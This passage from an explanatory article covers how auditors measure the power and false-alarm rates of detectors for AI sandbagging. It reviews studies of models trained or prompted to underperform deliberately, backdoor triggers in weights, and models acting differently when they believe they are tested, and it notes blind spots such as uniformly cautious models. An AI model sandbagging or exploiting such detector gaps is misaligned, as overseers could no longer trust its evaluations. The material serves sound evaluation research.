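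The test would reach 80% power if sandbagged tasks had an average ratio of about 1.26 with the same spread. The models that Taylor and colleagues had only instructed to sandbag typically doubled their scores, so the same test would detect nearly all of them. A power figure should therefore be reported with the kind of sandbagging it applies to. Averaging over many tasks would also raise power, but reaching 80% would take about 16 independent tasks, all sandbagged, and Oak sandbagged mainly on one.

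Assuming a normal distribution may understate the false-alarm rate. Ratios seldom fall far below 1 but can rise well above it, so the ratios for honest models probably have a longer upper tail than a normal curve. If we know only their average and standard deviation, we can guarantee only that at most 27% of them exceed the 5% cut-off. The false-alarm rate also applies to a single task, so testing an honest model on several tasks makes a false alarm more likely.

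The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on the share of tasks that are sandbagged, which nobody knows. With 28% power and a 5% false alarm rate, 85% of alarms would be correct if half of all tasks were sandbagged, but only 5% would be if one in 100 were. Researchers at the Institute (UK AISI) looked for overt signs of sandbagging in data from its past tests of many models and found none. This suggests obvious sandbagging has been rare, but it is weak evidence about models like Cedar, whose transcripts showed nothing suspicious. An auditor can avoid guessing the share of sandbagged tasks by reporting power divided by the false alarm rate, which is 5.5 here. An alarm multiplies the odds of sandbagging by this factor, whatever they were before.

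### How well the false alarm rate is known

The calculations so far treat the false alarm rate as exact, but auditors have to estimate it from a limited number of honest models. If a detector raises no alarms on *n* independent honest models, the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 honest models with no alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 14%. If the true rate were that high, the power were still 28% and one task in 20 were sandbagged, only 9% of alarms would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 honest models with no alarms, or 473 with one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, gives 3/*n* as a shortcut for the bound when the count is zero and the sample is larger than 30. It also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm before relying on a count of zero.

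Related models provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. By the earlier formula for the average of correlated scores, a group of *m* models with correlation ρ counts as only *m*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] independent models. Suppose the 20 honest models are five fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. They count as about seven independent models, and the bound rises from 14% to roughly 36%. If all five versions of a base model always respond alike, there are only four independent cases, and the bound is 53%. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in a formula for independent cases gives only an approximation.

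Tice and colleagues report honest ratios for 24 pairings of model and benchmark, all below 1.15. If the pairings were independent, up to 12% of honest ratios could still exceed 1.15. But the pairings come from only eight base models, and counting each base model as one case raises that upper limit to 31%. Most of the honest models also had prompts that encouraged accurate answers, so the sample hardly covers honest models with poor prompts or formatting problems.

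When testers build the honest models themselves, the false-alarm rate they measure applies only to models built in the same way. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for hidden trigger phrases by comparing a model's weights with those of clean fine-tuned models. The unadjusted score flagged two of six clean models whose training differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, but zero out of six is still consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

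False alarm rates can also differ greatly between ordinary models. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked each of five unmodified models 11 yes-or-no questions about whether they sandbag. Llama-3.1-8B gave six false confessions, Llama-3.3-70B gave three, and the other three models gave none. The pooled rate, 9 out of 55, is a poor estimate of the rate for any of these models.

The choice of honest models can also distort the estimate of power. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that caught 89% of sandbagging cases when the honest and sandbagging answers came from a mixture of models. It caught 2% when both kinds of answer came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model produced an answer.

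### What an auditor can still report

A detector can have a clear operating point without any honest data from the suspect model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for models that act more cautiously when they believe someone is testing them. Their method estimates how a model with a given overall score should answer each question, then flags unlikely patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. They set the cut-off so that it flagged 10% of 171 other models, and call this rate "a policy choice" about how many genuine models to re-examine. At that rate, the method caught at least 80% of the cases in which a prompt made a model cautious only on some questions.

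The 10% figure depends on the 171 models having behaved normally and on the suspect resembling them. The paper states both assumptions, so readers can judge them. The method is also weak against a model that is cautious on every question, because it looks like a naturally cautious one. If one model in 20 were selectively sandbagging, about 30% of the alarms would be correct.

A report on a noise test, or any other search for the best of many trials, can include the following even when no honest baseline exists:

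- The scores of all the trials. If 15 of 500 independent trials pass a cut-off that an honest trial passes 1% of the time, luck is an unlikely explanation (about one in 5,000), even if none of the 15 is high enough to stand out alone. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* develops this idea into a test that uses every p-value. In theory, the maximum matches the best possible test only when hits are very rare, fewer than about ten in 10,000 trials. The auditor has to choose between the two tests before seeing the scores.
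- The number of trials, what counts as one, and how they depend on each other. Kaur gives an example from a published safety report, which counted four harmful results among 328 prompts but had sampled five responses to each prompt. A reader cannot work out from those figures how often a single response is harmful.
- The null model and its assumptions, including whether the unchanged model samples its answers at random and whether all trials share the same questions.
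- The false alarm rate under each rival null. In the earlier example of 500 noised copies, a 12-point lead had a probability of 24% under one description of chance and 4% under another. A report that gave only the smaller figure would hide an unsupported choice.
- Power against planted effects of a stated size and kind, as Repantis and colleagues reported for JANUS. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Planted sandbagging avoids the labelling problem but may not resemble the real thing.
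- The winner's result on fresh items, with a confidence interval and the minimum detectable effect.
- A plain statement when the false alarm rate is unknown. Taylor and colleagues provide one. They write that ten models and one team of searchers are too few to estimate how well detection works.

None of this is common practice. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading developers and found only one measurement with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact total. Kaur found no explanation in any of them of how the trials depended on each other.

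### A specimen report

The figures below are invented, except for the comparison with 18 public models, which uses Gröger and colleagues' results.

> The auditors tested whether Model X deliberately underperforms on chemistry questions. They decided in advance to raise an alarm if the best noised copy beat the unchanged model by at least 10 points on fresh questions. They made 500 copies, using 100 noise vectors at five strengths each, and discarded none. Every copy answered the same 100 questions. The unchanged model scored 50, the median copy 47 and the best copy 62. All the answers are in the attached file. On 1,000 fresh questions, the best copy scored 61% and the unchanged model 50%, a gain of 11 points (95% interval 6.7 to 15.3), which raised an alarm. If noise never improves an honest model, luck would raise an alarm for fewer than one in 100,000 honest models. If noise improves honest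 models like this one as often as it improved 18 public models on school mathematics, about one in five would raise an alarm. The auditors have no honest version of Model X, so they do not know the false alarm rate. The same procedure raised an alarm for 6 of 20 models trained to hide 30 points of ability behind a password (95% interval 12% to 54%). All 20 came from one base model and one training method. Model X can score about 11 points higher than it did, but the test does not show whether it was underperforming on purpose.

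With 30% power and a false alarm rate of one in five, this alarm would raise the probability of sandbagging from 5% to only about 7%. With the luck-only rate, the same alarm would make sandbagging nearly certain. The accusation depends on how often noise improves honest models, so the report has to give both rates.

### Restoring ability or detecting intent

The finding that Model X can do better does not depend on either rate. Taylor and colleagues argue that developers may do best to focus on elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full performance, instead of trying to detect sandbagging. A detector has to avoid both missed sandbaggers and false alarms, while elicitation only has to ensure that no model ends up scoring below its ability. An unexpected gain in an honest model is therefore useful information instead of an error.

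In their training results, one correct demonstration raised Cedar from 31% to 59% on the hacking challenges and Oak from 28% to 64%. The same treatment raised two honest models at tic-tac-toe, Baobab from 28% to 98% and Maple from 5% to 59%. Because honest models improved too, the gains are poor evidence of sandbagging, but all four are useful measurements of what the models can do after a little training.

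Developers can also plan for sandbagging without first proving it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes building a stand-in model that cautiously represents how an untrusted model might behave in deployment if it had been sandbagging during evaluation. The developer then bases safeguards on the stand-in's performance.

A low score after elicitation training may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the training failed to bring it out. Two successes with two sandbagging models are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 78%. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag for their own reasons. A model could also perform well only on tasks that resemble its training, or fail so consistently that it never produces a good answer for reinforcement learning to reward. For open-ended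 research, there may be nobody who can write a correct demonstration. Training on other tasks is not a dependable substitute. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did not raise Oak's.

Taylor and colleagues therefore still want better detection. Evidence that a model is sandbagging would help developers and governments coordinate a response, and it would help check whether elicitation has worked. A developer that finds deliberate underperformance, rather than a formatting problem it can fix, also has reason to distrust the model's other test results.

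The two aims call for different standards of evidence. If an alarm only leads to more elicitation, a false one wastes some computing time, so a cut-off with a 20% false-alarm rate may be sensible. An accusation of deliberate underperformance needs either a much lower rate, measured on similar models that don't underperform deliberately, or direct evidence, such as a transcript in which the model writes out its reason for failing.
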